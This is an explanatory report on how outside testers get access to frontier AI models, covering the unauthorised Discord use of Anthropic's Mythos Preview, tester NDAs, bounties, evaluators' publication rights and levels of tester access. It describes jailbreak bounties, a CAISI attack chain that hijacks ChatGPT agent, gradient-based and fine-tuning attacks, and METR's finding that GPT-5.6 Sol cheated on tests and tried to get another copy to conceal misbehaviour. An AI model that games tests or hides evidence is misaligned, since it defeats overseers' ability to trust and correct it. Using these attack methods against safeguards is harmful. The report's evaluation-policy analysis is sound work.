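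Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, to check for dangers such as help with weapons and loss of human control. It had shared earlier versions with some pilot users outside the company.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak was "bound to happen". The likelihood of a leak depends on how careful those people were. If 3,000 people each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about 26%. But the group that Bloomberg described got in through someone who evaluated models for Anthropic, not through a known employee of a Glasswing partner, so an estimate based on the partners' staff doesn't cover this route.

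Anthropic had more reason than usual to be strict about who got in, because it had relaxed its control over what they could do once inside. It monitored use with probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity. They covered three kinds of request:

- prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm;
- high-risk uses that are sometimes legitimate, such as developing an attack on a known flaw;
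- common uses that could still do harm, such as searching for flaws.

The probes did not block any of these requests, because blocking them would have hindered the defenders the programme was meant to help. Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and many of the high-risk uses in models with strong hacking abilities that it released to the public.

### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the unauthorized access on April 21. The users belonged to a private Discord chat channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. They sometimes use bots to search public websites for details that AI companies have left exposed.

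Bloomberg's source asked to remain anonymous for fear of reprisal. In the longer extract on Slashdot, the source appears to be the contractor. This person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company they had done contract work for. Bloomberg did not name the company, for security reasons. The group combined this access with an educated guess about where Mythos Preview was located, based on how Anthropic had handled earlier models.

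The source said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. The group had given Mythos Preview tasks such as building simple websites and had avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic would not notice. The source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

Bloomberg's reporters saw documents in addition to hearing the source's account, and SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported that account. This is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it cannot show everything the group did with it. The group had used the model regularly for two weeks and reportedly still had access when the story appeared.

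Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, the company had found no evidence that the access went beyond that vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems. In its statement, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the group had used other unreleased models.

The story was embarrassing partly because, as Tech Brew (2026) pointed out, the Discord group got access to Mythos Preview before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks.

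### After the investigation began

Anthropic does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation or said when it cut off the group, which vendor was involved, or whether it changed how contractors get access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, followed different incidents, including the breaches in Irregular's tests. The Office of Representative Casar published a letter from House members that also concerned those breaches.

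Financial regulators were already worried about the model itself. The day after Bloomberg's story, the Reserve Bank of Australia said it was monitoring developments around Mythos and talking to other regulators, according to The Edge Singapore. Its statement addressed the risk to the financial system and did not announce an inquiry into the contractor.

The law firm CMS reports that Anthropic kept the number of organisations with access at around 40 after the White House asked it not to distribute the model more widely. In early June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations, including the South Korean phone company SK Telecom. The White House soon asked it to remove SK Telecom, whose parent group has large business interests in China, and Anthropic did so at once, according to Tom's Hardware.

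On June 12 the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to the public that week. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Some early users, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, could still use Mythos Preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

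No public evidence connects the order to the Discord group. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reports that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. He could not establish which group it was or how it had gained access, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their talks. The presidential adviser David Sacks instead attributed the order to a jailbreak of Fable 5 that he said Anthropic had refused to fix.

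Government checks on organisations would probably not have caught the Discord group. Before the order, the administration had reviewed a list of 111 organisations with early access to Mythos, according to a Washington Post report summarised in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026). Reviewing such a list can identify a company with worrying owners, but not a contractor who lets friends in.

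### Where a control could have stopped the group

An evaluator needs access only to the models they are evaluating, and only while the work lasts. Anthropic or its vendor should have limited the contractor's account to those models, but public reports suggest that neither did. If the contractor had been assigned to test Mythos Preview, the group probably wouldn't have needed to guess where it was. More likely, the contractor had permission to use other models, and Anthropic's systems accepted the same permission for this one. The claim about other unreleased models, if true, supports this explanation, but neither Anthropic nor the vendor has confirmed it.

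Better vetting might also have helped, since the contractor belonged to a group that searched for unreleased models. But background checks mainly cover things like criminal records and false qualifications, and an interest in new AI models would have seemed an advantage in someone applying to evaluate them.

The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the contractor's credentials. If other members logged in from their own computers, Anthropic or the vendor could have stopped them by accepting the credentials only from approved machines. This control would not have helped if the contractor typed in the prompts for everyone or let the others connect through an approved machine. The public accounts do not establish which happened, or whether the vendor had such a control. The contractor's agreement presumably prohibited sharing,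 but that would have deterred the contractor only if they expected to be caught.

A model on a developer's servers has an endpoint, the network address that receives requests for it. A hard-to-guess address is weak protection, as with Scale AI's open links. The more important control is for the endpoint to check that the account making the request has permission to use that particular model. With that check, the endpoint would have refused the group's requests even if the group had guessed the address correctly. The group's success suggests that the check was missing or too broad.

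Anthropic also had some warning. TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* notes that the Mercor breach was public before the launch, and quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik calling this kind of failure "entirely imaginable". Anthropic could have changed its naming pattern for the new model, but it had only about two weeks between the attack on LiteLLM and the launch, and it may not have known by then what the Mercor data revealed.

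Olejnik said that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models. The system card confirms that Anthropic was monitoring Mythos Preview, but the probes it describes were meant to detect hacking, and the group was building websites. That should have looked odd in a programme restricted to cybersecurity, though less so if it came from an evaluator, whose job may include trying all sorts of tasks.

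The cost might not have attracted attention either. Glasswing's price was $125 per million output tokens, which are the words or parts of words that a model writes. If the group made 100 websites of 20,000 tokens each, the output would have cost $250, a small amount for a firm whose business is evaluating models.

An alert based on who sent a request would have worked better than one based on what the request said. Anthropic knew which organisations and testers it had approved for Mythos Preview, so it could have flagged any request from another account, however harmless. It is unclear whether such an alert existed. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the access from Bloomberg, although it may have noticed something earlier without disclosing it.

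A limit on the contractor's account, enforced at the endpoint, looks like the most useful of these controls. It would have stopped the group regardless of how its members shared the login or what they asked the model to do. If the contractor had been approved to test Mythos Preview, however, the limit would not have helped. Anthropic would have had to notice that unauthorized people were using an approved account, which is much harder.

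### How serious it was

The group may have done no harm. Nobody has publicly linked it to a cyberattack, and a person planning one would be unwise to demonstrate the access to a journalist. But the claim that the group avoided hacking prompts comes from someone with a strong interest in making the episode sound innocent. Anthropic's logs could probably show whether the claim is true. Even if it is, avoiding those prompts was also the best way to keep the access, so it is weak evidence of what the members would have done if they had felt safe from detection.

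A hostile group in the same position could have done much more. The probes might have raised an alarm, but they would not have blocked the group's requests. It could have asked the model for a flaw in a widely used program and saved the answer before anyone responded. The flaw would have stayed useful until the program's maker fixed it, which can take a long time. When Anthropic later announced an expansion of Glasswing, it said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching the many flaws that such models find.

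In outside tests, however, the model failed to complete a simulated attack on the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs. Anthropic concluded that the model could carry out a whole attack by itself on at least small company networks with weak security. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a well-protected company might have resisted the model better, but a skilled attacker could have taken over where it got stuck.

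The access was also much narrower than a public release. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that offering the model to anyone with a credit card would have caused "chaos", because attackers would have had new ways into almost all software. A few people using it quietly for two weeks posed much less danger. The restrictions still kept out nearly everyone else and gave Mozilla and others time to fix their software. There is no sign that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still end the group's access, as OpenAI did with Sora.

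The more worrying possibility is that someone else got in the same way and told no one. The public knows about this group only because one of its members talked to a reporter. Lindner said that if a random Discord group had the model, China already had it too. That does not follow, because the group had a member with valid access and a foreign intelligence service might not. But intelligence services recruit insiders, and they have far more money and patience than hobbyists. The case is good evidence that the restrictions were weaker than Anthropic intended, but it doesn't establish whether anyone else got past them.

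### The drafts on Anthropic's own website

Details of Mythos had already leaked once, with no tester involved. On March 26, 2026, twelve days before the launch, Fortune told Anthropic that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to its blog were open to the public. Anthropic's website publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that Anthropic closed off the files that day and blamed "human error".

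Most of the files were old images and logos, but one was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. It described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking ability and warned that such models could outpace defenders. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft also set out the plan to give defenders early access. Another document described a private retreat for European chief executives at an English manor house. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

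The March exposure let people read about the model, whereas the April access let them use it. In March, Anthropic lost control over the timing of its announcement, and competitors learned a little early that a stronger model was coming, but nobody could have used the draft to attack a computer. Closing the files could not undo the exposure, because Fortune and at least two security researchers had already read them.

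The draft probably did not help the Discord group much. It revealed the model's name, which might have been useful to people searching for the model, but Anthropic itself published the name on the day the group says it gained access.

The two failures also need different remedies. Anthropic could have prevented the first by making new files private until someone chose to publish them. Stricter contracts and better vetting for outside testers would not have helped, because the mistake was Anthropic's own.

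## What testers must sign and how they are vetted

Outside testers usually sign an NDA before they see anything confidential, and the developer usually checks who they are. The terms vary widely. Some testers aren't allowed to reveal what they find, even about a model that anyone can already use. METR, however, has published a report on four developers, none of which had the right to approve it. The checks range from a short application form to a review of an organisation's security.

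### Bounties, a network of experts and paid assessors

Since July 2025 OpenAI has offered bounties to people who can get dangerous answers about biology from its models. Each bounty is for a universal jailbreak, here meaning one prompt that makes the model answer every question on a fixed list. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also set ten, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned these contests into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

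Anthropic has run similar bounties through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* describes one from 2024, in which participants attacked safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. In May 2025, Anthropic held another to test a new version of its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers (Anthropic, 2025).

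OpenAI (2023) recruited experts in fields from chemistry to child safety for its Red Teaming Network. It could call on them when a model needed testing, in some cases for as little as five hours a year. It also hires assessors, the organisations and specialists who check its claims about a model's safety.

| Programme | Who can take part | Pay | What testers must keep secret | May they publish? |
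|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounties, 2025–26 | People with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk | $25,000 for the first full jailbreak, raised to $50,000 in July 2026; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications, with no published end date | OpenAI mentions no right to |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounties, 2024–25 | Experienced red-teamers and people with proven skill at jailbreaking, by invitation | Up to $15,000 in 2024 and $25,000 in 2025 | Not stated in the announcements | Not stated |
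| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, 2023 | Experts with no conflict of interest; technical skill not required | Paid for their time, at an unpublished rate | Work on projects, often indefinitely | Their other research, yes; OpenAI has published many of the project findings itself |
| OpenAI's assessors, 2025 | Organisations and specialists that OpenAI selects | Money or usage credits, which some decline | Non-public information, including the contract's terms; some contracts end most secrecy after two years | Usually with OpenAI's written approval |

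The NDA for OpenAI's biology bounties is very broad and bars participants from publishing their prompts, showing the model's answers or quoting OpenAI's replies to their reports. The July 2026 announcement requires an NDA but doesn't list what it covers, so the current terms may be narrower, though nothing suggests that they are.

Unusually, OpenAI had already released the models. A participant who finds a jailbreak must keep quiet about it, while someone outside the programme who finds the same one has signed nothing. OpenAI therefore gains little secrecy about the model itself, but it does gain some control over what the most skilled attackers disclose. That may be worth having if they would otherwise post their methods online.

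Participants must sign an NDA for a chance at a reward, and most will win nothing. Under the earlier rules, only the first universal jailbreak earned the full $25,000. If 100 people each spend 40 hours on the challenge and OpenAI pays one full reward, the average is $6.25 an hour, or $12.50 at the new rate. Labenz heard that other GPT-4 testers were getting $100 an hour. Many participants may join for the challenge or the public benefit, but they are also likely to want to share what they learn.

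Anthropic has a stronger reason for secrecy in its bounties, since they give people access to safeguards that are not yet public. Its announcements do not mention an NDA, although participants may well have signed one. Anthropic has published its own results. In one bounty, it gave 183 active participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all of them in detail.

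### What OpenAI's assessors agree to

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors in November 2025. The excerpts seem to come from at least two kinds of agreement, because some refer to a "Supplier" and another to a "Researcher", so an assessor may have signed only some of these terms.

Suppliers may use their own results in research and academic publications, as long as the use is not commercial and reveals nothing confidential. They must also get OpenAI's written approval before they publish or disclose anything. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The reports it has reviewed include Apollo Research's on the model o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5.

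A model version's outputs stay confidential if that version is still unreleased when the supplier proposes to publish. Suppose a supplier tests two versions of a model in March. OpenAI releases one in April but never releases the other, which is helpful-only. In May, OpenAI can no longer object that the first version is unreleased, although it could still refuse permission on other grounds. The results from the helpful-only version remain confidential, and they may well be more important because they show what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

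The contract's terms are also confidential, so a supplier would need OpenAI's agreement to tell readers how much control the company had over the supplier's report. OpenAI has removed much of this problem for its own assessors by publishing the contract excerpts, but most developers do not seem to have done the same.

The researcher contract is less restrictive. Its duty of secrecy does not cover noncommercial research on a publicly available version of the model, so researchers can write more freely about a released model than participants in the biology bounty can. Most other information stops being confidential two years after OpenAI discloses it, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

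A two-year limit on confidentiality is sensible for a product plan, which will be out of date by then. It suits dangerous findings less well, because a method for getting a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious could still be useful to a terrorist after two years, and it isn't obvious that such a method is a trade secret. Two years is also far too long for a fault that OpenAI fixes in a week. A time limit that depended on the type of information would protect the public better than the same limit for everything.

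The researcher contract also allows disclosures that a law or court order requires. The researcher must try to keep these to a minimum and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception would not help a tester who thinks a regulator should know about a danger, because no law requires the report. That tester would have to rely on whistleblower law, which in the United States protects few outside testers.

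### What METR can publish

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, which protects it from the suspicion that a developer bought its conclusions. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR still depends on developers for access before launch, which comes with conditions.

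METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 under what it calls a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under the same terms in June 2026 (METR, 2026). It discloses these terms at the top of its reports, which is useful because readers might otherwise assume that an independent evaluator could publish whatever it liked.

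Lucas Sato of METR also listed what METR redacted from its earlier public report on GPT-5: some details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions. Readers cannot confirm his claim, but the list lets them judge whether it is plausible.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and not interfere with METR's conclusions. METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

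That legal right could have mattered because METR's measurements were inconclusive. The model often cheated on the tests, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted those attempts as failures, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes, and was 71 hours when it excluded them (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these figures robust.

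METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If some of those scores were not public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from drawing a conclusion from them. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted to, and the reassuring conclusion gave it little reason to. It would have more reason if private information pointed to a serious danger a few days before launch.

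Testers who receive private material from a developer can still publish critical reports. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review, and METR said in the summary that the argument did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. One critical review cannot show that developers never suppress criticism.

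### A report that developers could not veto

METR has also tried an arrangement that gives developers less control. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could suggest corrections but had no right to approve it.

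The companies could still influence the result. Each could redact or anonymise its own information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the project without public notice until it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew.

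Some of the restraint came from METR itself. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with developers. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editorial caution, and METR stands by its conclusions. But even without a veto in the contract, an evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to be more cautious about a developer's faults than about its strengths.

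An evaluator can avoid these pressures by testing a model after launch, with no help from the company. METR has done this with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. It does not need a developer's permission to publish such work. But the public can already use the model by the time anyone learns that it is dangerous, and the evaluator sees only what an ordinary customer sees.

### What government institutes may disclose

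UK AISI and CAISI work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives a fairly detailed account of the two institutes' findings, but does not state whether they need OpenAI's permission to publish. It also includes no excerpts from the agreements, whereas OpenAI's account of its private assessors includes excerpts from theirs.

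In July 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent. At first its experts thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws impossible to exploit. Then the experts combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

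UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining the classifiers or changing how it enforced its policies. It also reported the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. This view is encouraging, but it would be more convincing in a report that the institute was clearly free to write as it wished.

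A public body may find it easier than a small non-profit to insist on such freedom, because it has national security expertise that developers want and does not depend on them for money. But developers also choose whether to give it access, and Anthropic left UK AISI out of the testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. Unless a law gives an institute the right to test a model, it has to consider whether it will lose access to the next one if it publishes harsh criticism.

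### The case for broad NDAs

Developers have good reasons to ask testers for secrecy. The most obvious is that a published jailbreak tells attackers what to type. In 2026, when it put its model Fable 5 back into service, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It gives each jailbreak a score for four things:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
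- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find it

Anthropic sets a jailbreak's initial severity level by adding its scores on four items. On the last item, a jailbreak gets the full score if it is public and zero if a trusted tester keeps it confidential, so the same technique can move to a higher level when somebody posts it online. Each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below. Under this system, secrecy counts as a safeguard, at least until the developer has a better safeguard in place.

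NDAs also make developers more willing to share information. METR considers it valuable that a company can give outsiders technical details in confidence. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI let METR read the model's unedited reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A company would probably share much less if it expected such details to reach the press.

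Finally, a developer needs time to repair faults. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent would have been dangerous if malicious people had learned of it before OpenAI fixed the faults it exploited. After the repair, OpenAI could describe the attack publicly with little risk.

### The case against them

The ChatGPT agent case also shows that a developer may need very little time, since one business day of secrecy was enough. The biology bounties, by contrast, have no published end date for secrecy. Jailbreaks are generally harder to fix than ordinary security flaws, because a small change of wording may revive them, and biological information may need protection for many years. These are reasons to keep certain details secret for longer, but they hardly justify silence about everything a tester did, including conversations with the developer.

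A broad NDA can also stop testers from warning other companies about flaws their systems share. Anthropic promises never to try to stop people who find security flaws in its systems from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. OpenAI's published bounty terms contain no such exception. The NDA might prevent a participant from telling a competitor that a prompt that worked on GPT-5.5 also worked on the competitor's model. The full agreement may deal with this, but it isn't public.

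The more general objection is that readers cannot judge a test if they do not know its limits. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and a tester has a 20% chance of finding it in each week of work. The tester will probably miss it in one week but has about an 89% chance of finding it within ten. "We found no serious flaws" is therefore weak evidence after one week and much stronger after ten. A report that must leave out how long the tester had, or which version they tested, can make a superficial check look as reassuring as a thorough one.

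A developer's veto over publication can also distort the public record, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose testers evaluate ten models and find serious problems in three. If developers block two of the three critical reports, the public sees eight reports, only one of them critical. Readers will think that about 13% of the models have serious problems, when the true figure is 30%. Announcing every evaluation when it begins would help, because people would notice if a report never appeared.

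Developers can meet these objections without publishing dangerous details. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a tester had three weeks, used a helpful-only version and needed the developer's approval to publish. Knowing that the tester considers the model unsafe usually doesn't help an attacker either. A better NDA would protect the working prompts, the dangerous answers and the developer's technical secrets, but always let testers publish the test conditions and their overall conclusion. METR's reports on OpenAI's models come fairly close to this level of disclosure, but only because OpenAI approved them.

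This arrangement would still have drawbacks. A tester's conclusion could be wrong, and the developer might be harmed before it could reply. Giving the developer two weeks to comment and the right to publish its response alongside the report would solve most of that problem. In rare cases, publishing the conclusion would itself be dangerous, for example if it would alert attackers to a weakness in a widely used model that nobody could fix soon. A short delay is reasonable then, but the developer should not decide its length alone.

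### Safe harbour for people outside the programmes

Many people find flaws in AI models without an invitation or a contract. They have signed no NDA, but a developer may still sue them or close their accounts, because searching for a jailbreak often looks the same as trying to misuse the model. OpenAI expects that malicious users who try to develop a biological jailbreak will be flagged by its monitoring and eventually banned. It switched off these bans for UK AISI, but an unknown researcher would have no such exemption.

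A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to act against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow its rules. Anthropic's public security bounty, whose policy dates from May 2026, includes one. Researchers must not harm Anthropic's systems, keep any data they come across, or demand payment by threatening to publish a flaw. In return, Anthropic promises not to take legal action. It also promises to acknowledge each report within three business days.

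Anthropic's safe harbour promise not to take researchers to court if they act in good faith is useful but limited. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. The promise doesn't mention closing accounts, which is the more likely penalty and can end a researcher's work within minutes. The bounty also covers only flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to report them by email instead, and it is not clear whether the safe harbour protects people while they look for jailbreaks.

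Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* supports researchers' right to publish flaws, but asks them to agree on the timing with the company. They must not reveal a flaw to anyone else until Anthropic has given written notice. Neither document sets a deadline for that notice, so a researcher who never receives it must choose between staying silent and losing the protection. Concern for its reputation may keep Anthropic from delaying unreasonably, but researchers would not have to rely on that if there were a deadline of, say, 90 days.

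Coverage of jailbreaks is slowly improving. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for people who find jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes general jailbreaks that have no demonstrable effect on safety, but OpenAI invites researchers to apply to separate programmes when these are open. The programme for biology is the private bounty, which requires an NDA. Someone who finds a biological jailbreak in an OpenAI model can join that programme and accept the NDA, or stay outside it and be less certain how the company will react.

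A safe harbour that covered jailbreaks and protected accounts from bans would give people who jailbreak models a reason to report what they find. It would also make monitoring harder, because criminals could claim to be doing research. Developers could ask researchers to register before they start. Everyone who registered would have to give a name, and honest researchers could then ask for an exemption from automatic bans. Researchers who stayed anonymous would lose that protection but could still send in reports.

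### What vetting can catch

OpenAI asked applicants to the GPT-5 bounty to give their name, affiliation, a brief account of their record and a 150-word plan. By July 2026 it was asking for name, affiliation and experience. It also invites people from a vetted list of trusted biology red-teamers, but does not say how it vets them. For its Red Teaming Network, OpenAI looked for people with expertise, an interest in AI safety and no conflicts of interest.

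Organisations that want fewer restrictions face closer checks. Anthropic lets some users work without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. It manually reviews whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with its policies and how well they protect information. In October 2026 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals three tiers of access, so that teams can apply for the level that suits their work (Anthropic, 2026).

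These checks can stop an impostor, an incompetent applicant or someone who works for a competitor. A real name also makes the NDA enforceable, since a developer cannot sue an anonymous account. An affiliation means the tester's employer may have something to lose if the tester leaks.

However, Labenz, the artists who opened Sora and the contractor in the Discord group could all have passed a check of identity and skill. The artists' grievance seems to have grown during the programme, so an application form could not have revealed it.

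Vetting is no better at predicting carelessness. OpenAI and several of its competitors chose Irregular for its expertise in security testing, and Irregular still connected its test environment to the internet by mistake. Careful evaluators can also be attacked. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. The key only gave access to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Vetting METR's staff would not have prevented either incident, although checking how it stores keys might have.

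Stricter vetting would also turn away many honest people. Suppose 200 people apply and four of them would leak. A screen that identifies half of the leakers and wrongly rejects 10% of everyone else would reject two leakers and about 20 honest people, and would still let in the other two leakers. These figures are invented, but the real ones may be worse, because there is no well-known way to predict who will leak.

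### Who cannot take part

Program rules exclude some potential testers. Anthropic's security bounty is closed to people on sanctions lists and to residents of countries under US sanctions. OpenAI's biology bounty requires an existing ChatGPT account, which people usually lack in countries where OpenAI does not offer the service. The Red Teaming Network excluded people with conflicts of interest. That is sensible, but in a small field it may rule out some of the best-qualified experts, who often advise several companies.

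The NDA excludes people too. A journalist gains little by agreeing to keep every finding secret, and an academic whose career depends on publishing may be unwilling to. An activist group that wants to hold a developer to account has even less reason to sign. The remaining testers are more likely to be comfortable with the developer's terms. OpenAI could find the same faults with their help, but the public would hear about fewer of those faults.

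Skilled jailbreakers who work under pseudonyms face a similar choice, because they must give a name to apply. In May 2025, Anthropic began accepting reports from people who find universal jailbreaks for biological threats on public forums and social media. The company can therefore learn about some jailbreaks even if their inventors would never apply.

OpenAI has also tried to widen its pool of testers. Its Red Teaming Network sought people from different parts of the world, favoured those who spoke more than one language, and did not require technical skill. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, treat the choice of testers as one of the main decisions in designing a test. Testers with similar backgrounds are likely to miss the same things. For example, a biologist who tests only in English would not notice if a safeguard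 that works well in English failed in Yoruba.

The strictness of vetting should depend on what the tester receives. A bounty hunter who attacks a public model gets little more access than an ordinary customer, so a developer can admit strangers and accept the risk of choosing some badly. Someone who receives a helpful-only version, or the unedited reasoning of an unreleased model, could do much more damage, which justifies close checks.

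## How much access testers get and how it is secured

Most outside testers can only send a model questions and read its answers. Deeper access would help them find dangers they would probably miss with questions alone, but it would also give them more to leak. Developers limit that risk with controls such as expiring accounts. In 2026 Google also tried a method that hides the model's weights from the tester and the tester's questions from the developer.

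### Five levels of access

| Level | What a tester can discover | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | How the model behaves for a customer, and which jailbreaks work | The model's answers and, before launch, its abilities |
| A version with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Direct help with harmful tasks |
| Visible reasoning | Signs that the model cheated, held back or noticed the test | Text that a competitor could use to train its own model |
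| Output probabilities or fine-tuning | Rare behaviour, and abilities that safety training has hidden | Details of the model's design, and recipes for undoing its safety training |
| Full weights | The inner causes of the model's behaviour, and attacks that are hard to find by trial and error | The whole model |

Testers with "black-box" access see only a model's inputs and outputs. "Grey-box" access also shows some of its inner workings, and "white-box" access shows all of them. Researchers don't use these labels consistently. Charnock and colleagues count visible reasoning as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as grey-box, so a report has to specify exactly what its testers could see.

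With ordinary API use, a tester can easily miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question once in 10,000 tries, a tester who asks it 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing that answer, and would need to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that there are also far too many possible questions to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

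Testing a helpful-only version of a model, which has the safeguards removed, shows whether the model is unable to do something or only refuses to. If the ordinary version refuses to explain how to make a toxin, for example, the tester still doesn't know whether it could.

Visible reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can show that the model failed a test on purpose or recognised the test. But Casper and colleagues caution that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they made those decisions. Harmless-looking reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe.

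A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and then picking one. If the server returns these probabilities, a tester can calculate the chance of a rare answer instead of waiting for it to appear. For a three-word answer whose words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01, the chance is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The tester can calculate this from a few requests instead of 30,000.

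The same numbers can reveal how wide the model is, meaning how many numbers it passes from one layer to the next. Suppose the width is 8,000 and the model knows 100,000 words. In its last step, the model multiplies those numbers by a fixed table of weights to get 100,000 scores, which it turns into probabilities. The scores can't all vary independently, so someone who collects complete sets of them will find that after about 8,000 sets, each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Returning probabilities for only the few most likely words makes this harder.

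Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. A tester who can fine-tune a model can better judge the worst it could do. However, an attacker who obtained the tester's examples could use them on any copy of the model that allows fine-tuning.

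### What the weights add

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the chance of a given answer. An attack program can use the gradient to improve a prompt step by step instead of guessing. According to Casper and colleagues, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient-based attacks on open models, then also worked on the closed ones. A developer that refuses testers this kind of access may therefore still face attackers who use open models as a substitute.

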